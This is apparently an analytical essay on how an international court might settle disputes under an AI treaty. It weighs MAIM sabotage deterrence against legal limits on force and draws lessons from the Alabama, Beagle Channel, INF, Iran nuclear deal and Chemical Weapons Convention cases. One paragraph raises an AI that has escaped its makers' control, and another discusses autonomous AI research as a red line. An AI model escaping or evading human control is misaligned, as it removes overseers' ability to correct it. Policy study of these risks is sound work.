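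The 20 per cent threshold depends on invented numbers, most of all on the value of striking. If B might retaliate with nuclear weapons, a strike might be worth only 0.2 to A, and A would need to be more than 80 per cent sure before attacking. The United States and China should therefore be much slower to attack each other than to attack a country that can't hit back. An early acquittal could matter a great deal to a smaller state under suspicion.

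### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. The expectation of these attacks is meant to deter every government from trying to build superintelligence alone.

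The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still retaliate after being attacked, but the comparison is loose. In a model set out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an attacker with a 10 per cent chance of destroying its enemy's arsenal would strike only if the gain were more than nine times the damage from retaliation. The same model assumes that a country which built a controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would dominate its rivals completely, so it would have no retaliation to fear. If that is right, the rivals have to act before the project succeeds, which gives them good reason to threaten sabotage early and also to carry it out on weak evidence.

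Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that *Superintelligence Strategy* does identify a line, which is AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy rather than helping human researchers. They call this "intelligence recursion". They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that the law routinely relies on vague words like "reasonable".

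The comparison with national law weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Vague standards work in national law because a judge decides what was reasonable and both sides have to accept the ruling. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each government would decide for itself whether a rival's AI had become too autonomous, and the rival would learn of the decision when sabotage disabled its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines and verify each other's conduct, and they suggest location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Those measures would produce the evidence a court needs, but MAIM has no neutral body to weigh it.

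Timing is another point of dispute. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the plan depends on rivals detecting and interrupting dangerous progress before anyone builds an AI smarter than people. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines if the later ones left too little time. Earlier lines would give more warning but flag more harmless projects, and each false alarm might lead to an attack on a lawful data centre.

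The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so a determined government might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences if it expected a firm response. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would slow it down by forcing it to spend money on protection, and hiding or fortifying the project would reveal its intentions. They seem too confident about this last point, since a government with a lawful AI programme would also have good reason to protect it from a neighbour that had announced plans to sabotage it.

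Protecting AI projects better also leaves rivals with more violent options for stopping them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would have to rely on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals might see as an escalation, but governments would then have to leave their most valuable technology exposed to spies and thieves.

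Their most persuasive reply is that many of these dangers would exist without MAIM. Governments already spy on each other's AI work and prepare cyberattacks, and a country that feared losing everything might attack even if no one had published a doctrine. Declaring a ladder of responses in advance could be safer than improvising. They also think deterrence could lead to verified agreements, because a government under threat has a reason to accept inspections.

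Other proposals would make waiting safer. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also use resilience to deter conflict, without disrupting American progress in AI. In the worked example, suppose better defences raised the value to A of waiting while B cheats from 0.1 to 0.3. A would then strike only if it put the chance that B was cheating above 33 per cent, rather than 20 per cent. Resilience could therefore give a court more time, though it would help little against a rival whose AI could defeat every defence.

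### Whether self-defence covers a strike

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or, under Article 51, a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Training an AI model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can nevertheless count as an act of war, and that sabotage is therefore a proportionate defence. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. It bases Protective Actions on the Charter's Article 51 and "longstanding precedent", because the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act first.

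The precedents give limited support for bombing a training run in self-defence. Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels, on the American side of the Niagara River. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Bombing a training run might conceivably meet that test in the run's last days, if the attacker had strong evidence that the finished model would be used as a weapon at once. It would not meet the test months earlier, when it would be most effective.

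Attacks on more distant threats have a weaker legal basis. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, arguing that it was meant to produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. States still argue that such attacks are lawful, as Israel did over Iran in 2025, but most governments have never accepted the argument. If fear of what a rival might do with a future technology were enough to justify force, almost any state could claim the right to attack another.

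The Charter also forbids threats of force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the World Court explained that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. The threats at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder would therefore be hard to defend legally, even if no one carried them out. Quieter sabotage is harder to classify. A cyberattack that only corrupted a training run might not amount to force. It could perhaps qualify as a countermeasure, but only if the target state had already broken an obligation. No treaty now forbids states from building superintelligence, so there is no breach to respond to. An AI treaty would create that obligation, and a breach would give other states a lawful basis for some responses short of force.

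An AI that had escaped its makers' control would raise a different problem. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (Future of Citizenship, October 2026) asks how international law treats the use of force to stop rogue AI. The closest existing argument concerns armed groups. The United States and some other governments claim that they may attack such a group abroad if the country it operates from is unwilling or unable to stop it. Applying this argument to software would be a considerable stretch, and the host government could defeat it by switching the machines off itself.

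A ruling that a state had broken the treaty would not make an air strike against it lawful, because breaking a treaty is not the same as attacking another country. But having a court, especially a fast one, could make it harder for a government to argue that a strike was necessary. A government that could have obtained an interim order within days would struggle to explain why it had no choice but to bomb. A government would have a better excuse if the court took two years or if the accused state could block the case.

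### Evidence on rulings and conflict

No court has ruled on a secret AI programme, so the nearest statistical evidence comes mostly from disputes over territory. Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Paul Hensel, in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), compared attempts to settle claims over land, sea and rivers in the Americas and Western Europe. States were more likely to carry out the resulting agreements when they came from arbitration or adjudication by an international institution. This is encouraging for a court, but compliance and peace are different outcomes, since two states may ignore a ruling for decades without fighting.

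Rulings may work partly because they protect politicians from blame. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006), Todd Allee and Paul Huth examined territorial disputes from 1919 to 1995 and found that leaders were more likely to choose legal settlement over direct talks when concessions would hurt them politically at home. A president who would look weak for giving away an island in negotiations can blame the judges if a court awards it to the other country. The leader of a country ordered to close a data centre might welcome the same excuse, particularly if the AI company that owned it had powerful political allies.

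States can also benefit from clear law without going to court. Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?* (2011). They found that states were more likely to settle peacefully when one of them had a clearly stronger legal claim, since both sides could then predict what a fair settlement would look like. An AI treaty could give negotiators similar guidance about a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but much less guidance about whether a new research method makes AI development more efficient.

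All such evidence has a serious weakness, because states choose which disputes to submit. Allee and Huth's finding suggests that some leaders go to court when they have already decided to compromise and need someone to blame. These leaders would probably have obeyed almost any ruling, so their compliance is weak evidence that the court made a difference. The bias can also run the other way, because governments may go to court only when talks have failed, which leaves courts with the hardest cases. Statistical methods can adjust for differences that researchers can measure, such as military strength or type of government, but a leader's private willingness to lose is much harder to measure.

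This matters particularly for compulsory jurisdiction. A treaty that let any member bring a complaint would send judges the disputes that governments now keep away from them, including those in which the accused would rather fight than give way, so compliance would probably be lower than it has been in the past. Delay also matters less in territorial disputes than in most others, because a disputed island stays the same size during five years of legal argument, while an AI programme does not.

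### The Alabama and the Beagle Channel

The best-known case of arbitration calming a crisis arose from the American Civil War. The *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy, captured or destroyed more than 60 Union merchant ships. After the war, the United States accused Britain of breaking its duty as a neutral by letting the ship sail. Some American politicians demanded enormous damages, and a few suggested that Britain could settle the claims by ceding Canada.

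The two governments agreed to arbitration in the 1871 Treaty of Washington. Britain expressed regret for the ship's escape and agreed to let the arbitrators judge its past conduct by a set of neutrality rules. The case nearly collapsed when the United States also claimed for indirect losses, including the cost of a longer war. The arbitrators, who sat in Geneva, declared in June 1872 that those claims had no legal basis, which kept Britain in the case. In September they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold, and Britain paid.

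The Beagle Channel arbitration went much worse. Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the southern tip of South America, whose ownership also affected rights to the surrounding sea. In 1971 they agreed to submit the dispute to five judges of the World Court, sitting as arbitrators under the formal authority of the British Crown. Their 1977 award gave the islands to Chile. Argentina, by then under a military junta that had not agreed to the arbitration, declared the award void in January 1978. That December it prepared to invade, but called off the operation at the last moment as Pope John Paul II offered to mediate. The two countries signed a treaty in 1984, under which Chile kept the islands but accepted limits on its rights at sea.

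Loizides and Raff, in *International Arbitration as a Tool for Peace*, count both cases as successes and credit the Beagle Channel arbitration with reducing tensions and giving diplomacy more time. The proceedings may well have done that while they lasted, but Argentina came closer to war after losing than it had been while the judges were deliberating. The ruling eventually had some value, because the final treaty followed it on who owned the islands, but the two governments needed a different kind of third party to reach that treaty.

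The stakes explain much of the contrast. Britain had to pay for past damage, which it could easily afford and which left its power intact. It also had reason to settle because, as a great naval power, it did not want neutral countries building warships for its enemies in a future war. Argentina had to accept a permanent loss of territory and sea. An order to dismantle an AI programme would resemble the Argentine case more than the British one, especially if the government believed that the programme would decide its country's future place in the world. After six years of proceedings, as in Argentina's case, the government that receives a judgment may also not be the one that promised to respect it.

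Outside enforcement can make such a loss easier to impose. The 1995 peace talks on Bosnia nearly failed over Brčko, a town on the corridor joining the two halves of the Bosnian Serb territory. The parties left it to arbitrators, who eventually created a self-governing district that formally belonged to both of Bosnia's rival entities. Loizides and Raff note that an international administrator, backed by NATO peacekeepers, could compel the parties to comply, and that a party that refused risked losing its share. Those peacekeepers were policing a small country exhausted by war, whereas nobody could station a comparable force around the data centres of the United States or China.

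## Two accusations of breach without a court: the INF missile treaty and Iran's nuclear programme

The *Alabama* claims went to arbitration because Britain and the United States both agreed to it. Arms control disputes rarely go to arbitration. Two resemble the kind an AI treaty would be most likely to produce, in which one government accuses another of secretly building something forbidden. No independent judge had the power to rule on either accusation. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF missile treaty, and the treaty collapsed without any fighting. Western governments accused Iran of breaking its nuclear obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran.

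### The INF Treaty and its commission

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Each side could inspect the other's sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and ten times a year by the end. These inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so the United States had no right to inspect Russian sites when it later began to suspect a new Russian missile.

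The INF treaty left disputes to a Special Verification Commission made up only of the parties' own officials. Either side could call a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance" (Reif 2016, *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*). The commission could act only by agreement, so a finding against Russia would have needed Russia's consent. MIRI's proposed council of two would put the United States and China in the same position.

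American officials raised concerns with Russia in private from 2013. In July 2014 they publicly accused it of testing a banned cruise missile, but they did not release the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) notes that Washington had described the types of information it gave Moscow but had not published the details. Governments usually keep such details secret to protect their spies and satellites. As a result, outsiders had to take the accusation on trust, and Russian officials could complain that it was too vague to answer.

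Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, finally explained the charge in November 2018. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed land launcher to a range of more than 500 km if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful by itself, much as each stage of the two-stage training run stays under the limit.

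Russia insisted that the missile's range was below 500 km, and it made accusations of its own. A timeline by NTI (2019), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, dates one of them to 28 July 2014. Russia objected to the Mk-41 launchers that the United States planned to install in Eastern Europe for missile defence, because they could also fire cruise missiles. It also complained about American armed drones. Russia's accusations were mostly about what the treaty meant, whereas the American charge was mainly about what a missile had done.

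### Two meetings in five years

Neither government called a meeting of the commission for more than two years after the public accusation. The United States requested one in October 2016, and delegations from both countries met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November, along with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had also taken on Soviet obligations. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) gives the dates and participants but no result. Reif's *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (2016) reports that the meeting was the commission's first in 13 years. The Congressional Research Service found that both sides repeated their complaints and made no progress. Another session in December 2017 also made no progress.

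By then the dispute had become harder to settle. The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* recounts that American officials said until at least January 2016 that Russia had not deployed the missile. By February 2017 newspapers were reporting that it had. In 2014 Russia would have had to abandon a test programme, but three years later it would have had to withdraw and destroy missiles that its army was already using.

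President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that he planned to leave the INF treaty. On 4 December his government gave Russia 60 days to comply, and talks in Geneva failed on 15 January 2019. That month Russia showed foreign officers what it said was the 9M729's launch container and gave the missile's range as 480 km. The United States did not attend, objecting that nobody can tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it on the ground. On 2 February it suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. President Putin suspended Russia's obligations within hours, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

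The two countries had little reason to fight over this missile. Each could already destroy the other with longer-range weapons, so the 9M729 did not shift power in the way that can lead a state to attack before its rival grows stronger. The United States could also leave the treaty lawfully and match whatever Russia had built. On 18 August, 16 days after withdrawing, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a range of more than 500 km, using a Mk-41 launcher, the type Russia had complained about. The Pentagon said the system was different from the one in Romania, but the test made Russia's complaint seem more plausible.

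A dispute over AI might end as quietly, unless the accuser feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

### What a judge could have settled about the missile

The 9M729's range was a question of fact that independent engineers could probably have settled with access to the missile, its fuel tanks and its test records. An article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged Russia to prove its claim through the commission. But both governments had something to hide. Russia would have had to open up a new weapon to inspection, and the United States would have had to show its intelligence to the inspectors. A court could have heard both sides in closed session, but neither had any duty to cooperate with one.

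Judges could also have ruled on the Mk-41 launchers, largely from the treaty's definitions and the launcher's design. The commission never separated the two disputes, so each government could answer the other's accusation with its own. If a court had ruled against both, Russia might have found it easier to give up the missile, because the United States would have had to change something too. That assumes Russia wanted the treaty to survive, which is doubtful. Putin had declared in 2007 that it no longer served Russia's interests, according to The Week's *What is the INF treaty and why has Donald Trump pulled out?*

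Russia and the United States both disliked that the treaty left China free to build the missiles they had given up. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, mentions Russia's concern, and Cameron (2019), in *The U.S. officially withdrew from the INF Treaty*, counts China as a factor in the American decision. No ruling about the 9M729 could have removed that reason for leaving. A ruling against Russia could even have ended the treaty sooner, since proof of a material breach would have given the United States another legal ground for withdrawal.

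A commission without judges can work when both governments want it to. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI agreements from several arms treaties, including START I, which cut American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries settled their disputes under that treaty through diplomacy and a commission that also decided by consensus. Under its successor, New START, the commission stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The commission broke down over a quarrel unrelated to counting warheads, and an AI commission run by the United States and China could collapse just as easily over Taiwan.

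### The Iran deal's 65-day procedure

The Iran nuclear deal had a much stricter timetable. In July 2015, Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its enrichment of uranium in exchange for the lifting of sanctions. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, whose annex contains the dispute procedure.

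| Stage | Who considers the complaint | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Officials from all participants | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
| Foreign ministers | Ministers of the participants | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
| Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them | One member chosen by each side and one independent member | 15 days |
| Joint Commission again | Officials from all participants | 5 days |
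| Security Council | Fifteen member states | 30 days from notification |

The whole procedure would take 65 days if nobody agreed to an extension and the complainant acted at once. The Advisory Board was the part most like a court. Its independent member would usually have had the deciding vote, but its opinion would not have been binding. After the 35 days of talks, a complainant that was still dissatisfied could stop keeping its own promises, notify the Security Council, or do both.

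Notification started the procedure known as snapback. Within 30 days the Council had to vote on a resolution to *continue* lifting the sanctions. If that resolution failed, six older sanctions resolutions would return automatically at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of the 30 days. China or Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing new sanctions, but here a veto could only defeat the resolution that kept sanctions off, so any one of the Western permanent members could bring them back. Iran's supporters could not avoid the vote by delaying it, because the Council's president had to put a draft forward if nobody else did so within ten days.

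Iran could hardly use this last stage. If its complaint about American sanctions went unresolved, it could notify the Council too, but the vote would still be about sanctions on Iran. Its only practical remedy was to stop complying, and Resolution 2231 recorded in advance that Iran would treat a return of UN sanctions as grounds for doing so. An AI treaty that punished only one side's breaches would leave the other side with the same remedy.

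### How 35 days became five years

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, as IAEA inspectors verified, and then began to exceed them openly. It said it was responding to the American breach. On 14 January 2020 Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, started the dispute procedure.

The participants extended the first deadline within ten days, and on 4 February they extended it indefinitely, according to a chart of the procedure by Iran Watch, an American group that tracks Iranian weapons programmes. They had sensible reasons, because the issues were complicated and the E3 wanted to save the deal, but an unlimited extension removed the pressure to settle. The E3 didn't notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, more than five and a half years after they started a procedure meant to reach that point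 in 35 days.

Iran's stockpile had meanwhile grown far beyond the deal's limit of 300 kg of uranium in gas form, enriched to 3.67 per cent. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward's *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), the notification that the E3's diplomats sent to the UN, gives the figures. In November 2019 Iran had 372.3 kg, about a quarter over the limit, enriched to at most 4.5 per cent. By May 2025 it had 8,413.3 kg, 28 times the limit. That included 408.6 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to the 90 per cent that weapons need.

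A faster ruling would not necessarily have stopped this. Iran had announced that it was over the limit, so no court was needed to establish that. The governments disputed whether the American withdrawal excused Iran. A court could have ruled on that in 2020, when Iran could still have reversed most of what it had done. But the ruling might well have embarrassed the United States, which had already left the deal and would probably not have obeyed.

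### The vote of 12 June 2025

The IAEA was pursuing a separate complaint about Iran's obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which applied regardless of the 2015 deal. Its inspectors had found traces of uranium at places in Iran that the government had never declared, and Iran had not explained them convincingly. The agency's board of 35 governments passed five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 asking Iran to cooperate.

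On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 and says the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The secret programme it describes had ended in the early 2000s, and the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb in 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told CNN a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

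The board put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council. It also declared support for talks between Iran and the United States, whose next round was due that weekend in Oman. The governments behind these choices wanted to increase pressure and still leave room for a deal. Iran responded the same day by announcing that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", as Michigan Public reported in *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

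Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. IAEA inspectors had to cancel a visit to a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan planned for 13 June, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Whether the finding led to the attack

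The finding probably did not trigger Israel's attack, although the attack came within a day of the vote, because Israel had already been preparing it. Israel had smuggled drones into Iran in advance, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered the operation the previous November and originally planned it for April. On the day of the vote, UN Geneva (2025) mentioned rumours of an impending Israeli attack. A deadline set by Trump could also explain the date. He had given Iran 60 days to accept a deal, and he pointed out on 13 June that it was day 61.

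The finding may still have helped Israel justify a decision it had already made, because its ministers could now cite the judgement of an international agency as well as Israel's own intelligence. The IAEA had made no such finding against Iraq before Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, which the Security Council condemned. In June 2025 the leaders of the G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, and the Council issued no condemnation. The finding probably explains part of the difference. But Iran had also supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israel, and the United States, which voted for the 1981 resolution, would almost certainly have vetoed one in 2025.

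The finding may also have made no difference to Israel's decision. Israel had bombed Osirak, and a Syrian reactor in 2007, without waiting for an IAEA finding. If the board had postponed its vote, Israel would probably have attacked anyway, perhaps on the same day. On the public evidence, the finding seems to have influenced other governments' reactions more than Israel's decision to attack, though Israeli cabinet papers might one day show otherwise.

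The timing could still have done harm. The board announced that Iran was in breach but could not make it comply, and the IAEA can only report a violator to the Security Council, where Russia and China could protect Iran. A finding that cannot be enforced can make an attack more likely, as it did for state A in the worked example.

The word "non-compliance" adds to the risk because it can mean anything from failing to explain old traces of uranium to building a bomb. The resolution is fairly careful about this, but news reports and politicians will usually repeat only the verdict. Judges would have to state which facts they found proved, which might make a finding harder to misuse, though a government that wanted a pretext could still quote only the first line.

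### Snapback and the argument over whether it happened

The E3 said they took no part in planning or carrying out the June attacks. In July they offered to postpone snapback if Iran took steps that included letting inspectors back, accounting for its enriched uranium and returning to talks. They had little time left, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. When the offer failed, they notified the Security Council on 28 August.

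On 19 September, only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions off, with nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no member had a veto. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months. They pointed out that Iran had signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to resume cooperation. France replied that Iran had still refused to say where its highly enriched uranium was. The proposal lost by the same margin, and according to the E3, the old sanctions returned on 28 September.

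Russia and China denied that any UN sanctions had returned. The Russian representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia had already set out its main legal objection in a statement that its diplomat Polyanskiy sent to the UN (*Letter dated 29 August 2025*). It argued that the Joint Commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint of January 2020, so the E3 had skipped a compulsory stage and their notification was invalid. Russia also argued that the E3 could not rely on the deal because they had broken it themselves by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023.

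The E3 answered that the deal's coordinator had publicly acknowledged their complaint on the day they made it, and that the commission had met about it on 26 February 2020. Britain also argued that the E3 did not have to prove either point. Under paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, a participant only has to notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". This wording makes Britain's argument strong, but paragraph 37 of the deal itself says that the notification should describe the complainant's efforts to exhaust the earlier stages, which gives Russia's reading some support.

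The argument about the October deadline also depends on whether the notification was valid. If it was, the old sanctions returned in September, so Resolution 2231 did not expire and the Council can go on dealing with Iran's nuclear programme. If it was invalid, the resolution expired on 18 October and the Council's consideration of the programme ended with it. The E3 rejected the second view in *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (UN Security Council, 2025), but nobody had the authority to decide between the two views.

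The United States had already tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Almost every other Council member, including Britain and France, replied that the United States was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action, and the sanctions did not return. In 2025 the UN Secretariat accepted the E3's notification and put the sanctions lists back online. On both occasions officials followed the view of most Council members. This is a practical way to settle a dispute, but it doesn't persuade the losing side that the law was against it.

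### From one war to another

In November 2025 the IAEA board passed another resolution calling on Iran to cooperate, and Iran responded by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Two weeks later, according to Reuters (2026), the United States used a Security Council meeting on the sanctions to further justify the war. Russia's ambassador replied that IAEA reports had never corroborated the claims about an Iranian bomb.

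The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April and Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April, but fighting had resumed by September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), published that month, describes the United States destroying five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hitting American targets in Jordan. On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, a step that the June 2025 resolution had left for later. Two wars had begun in the 15 months between the resolution and the report.

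The Council could do little with the report. Snapback can restore sanctions without a vote, but governments still have to agree on who will supervise them. China and Russia say the committee responsible for the Iran sanctions no longer exists, so they have refused to give it a chair or a panel of experts. The dispute spread to the Council's monthly programme and to the leadership of its other committees, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. By August the deadlock over those posts had lasted a record eight months (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

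On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although the draft had 11 votes in favour (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Snapback was designed so that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but a veto could still block the work of enforcing them. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it made the closure of a data centre automatic but left a council of governments to choose the inspectors.

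Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iranian officials also accuse the United States and Israel of bombing the sites, making inspection impossible, and then using the lack of inspection against Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Both sides' complaints have some truth. The war made inspections dangerous, but Iran had been restricting them for years before it.

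The attacks left outsiders knowing less about Iran's uranium than before. When the June 2025 war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Under its guidelines, the IAEA should check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. The agency doesn't know the exact location of the Isfahan site that its inspectors were due to visit on the first day of the war.

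### What a court could have done about Iran

A court would have been most useful on the legal questions about snapback. Judges could have decided from a small set of documents whether the E3 had completed the dispute procedure, and with a short deadline they could probably have ruled before the sanctions returned. Russia and China might have ignored a ruling for the E3, but defying a court whose authority they had accepted would have been harder to defend than a disputed reading of paragraph 36. Such a ruling would also have given the UN Secretariat firmer grounds for restoring the sanctions.

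For the uranium traces, by contrast, the inspectors already had most of the evidence they could get without Iran's help, so a court could have treated Iran's silence as evidence against it and ruled years before the board did. But the court could not have found the missing material unless Iran had opened more sites. An early ruling might have put pressure on Iran while its stockpile was small. It might equally have led Iran to expel the inspectors, since Iran responded to the board's findings with a new enrichment plant and a cancelled agreement.

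A court created under the 2015 deal or the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have prevented the June attack only by persuading Israel, which had joined neither agreement and so could not be ordered to wait. The United States had left the deal seven years earlier. However quickly it ruled, a court under an AI treaty would face the same difficulty with any militarily powerful state that refused to join or withdrew.

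A court might have helped Israel to wait by getting inspectors into the new Isfahan site sooner. That would have required an order within days of Iran declaring the site, Iranian cooperation, and inspectors whose report Israel would believe. Israel had distrusted Iran's declarations for two decades, and a single visit would probably not have changed its mind. The same visit might have reassured a country whose suspicions of its rival were newer and weaker.

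## Inspections and findings of blame under the Chemical Weapons Convention

By the time the United States suspected a new Russian missile, its right to inspect Russian sites had lapsed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the right to request an inspection does not expire. Any member can have international inspectors sent to a suspected site in another member state at 12 hours' notice.

The convention took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees it through a conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 governments and a secretariat of inspectors under a director-general. The convention is the closest working model for AI treaty drafts that rely on a council, and MIRI borrowed from it when drafting its treaty.

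### Ten days to explain

A government that doubts another's compliance should normally begin by asking it for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the other state has ten days to answer. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the Council has 24 hours to pass it on and another 24 to return the answer, so the exchange can take 12 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can request further clarification, and then a special session of the Council. The Council may have experts examine the available information as part of the further clarification. These later steps have no deadlines. After 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the government can request a special session of the full conference.

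In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain demanded that Russia explain by midnight the next day, although the convention allows ten days to answer a request for clarification. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for the OPCW, notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that this demand did not follow the convention's procedure. He adds that Britain treated the attack mainly as a criminal case and asked the OPCW only for technical help, such as confirming which poison was used.

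Governments still use the clarification procedure. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said some members had invoked it over Sudan, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The Washington Post had reported that the Sudanese authorities secretly stockpiled chlorine, tested chlorine bombs and drew up a list of targets.

### How a challenge inspection works

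A government can request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control without asking that member questions first. It must explain its suspicion and provide the information behind it. The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all Council members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other members don't vote to stop it.

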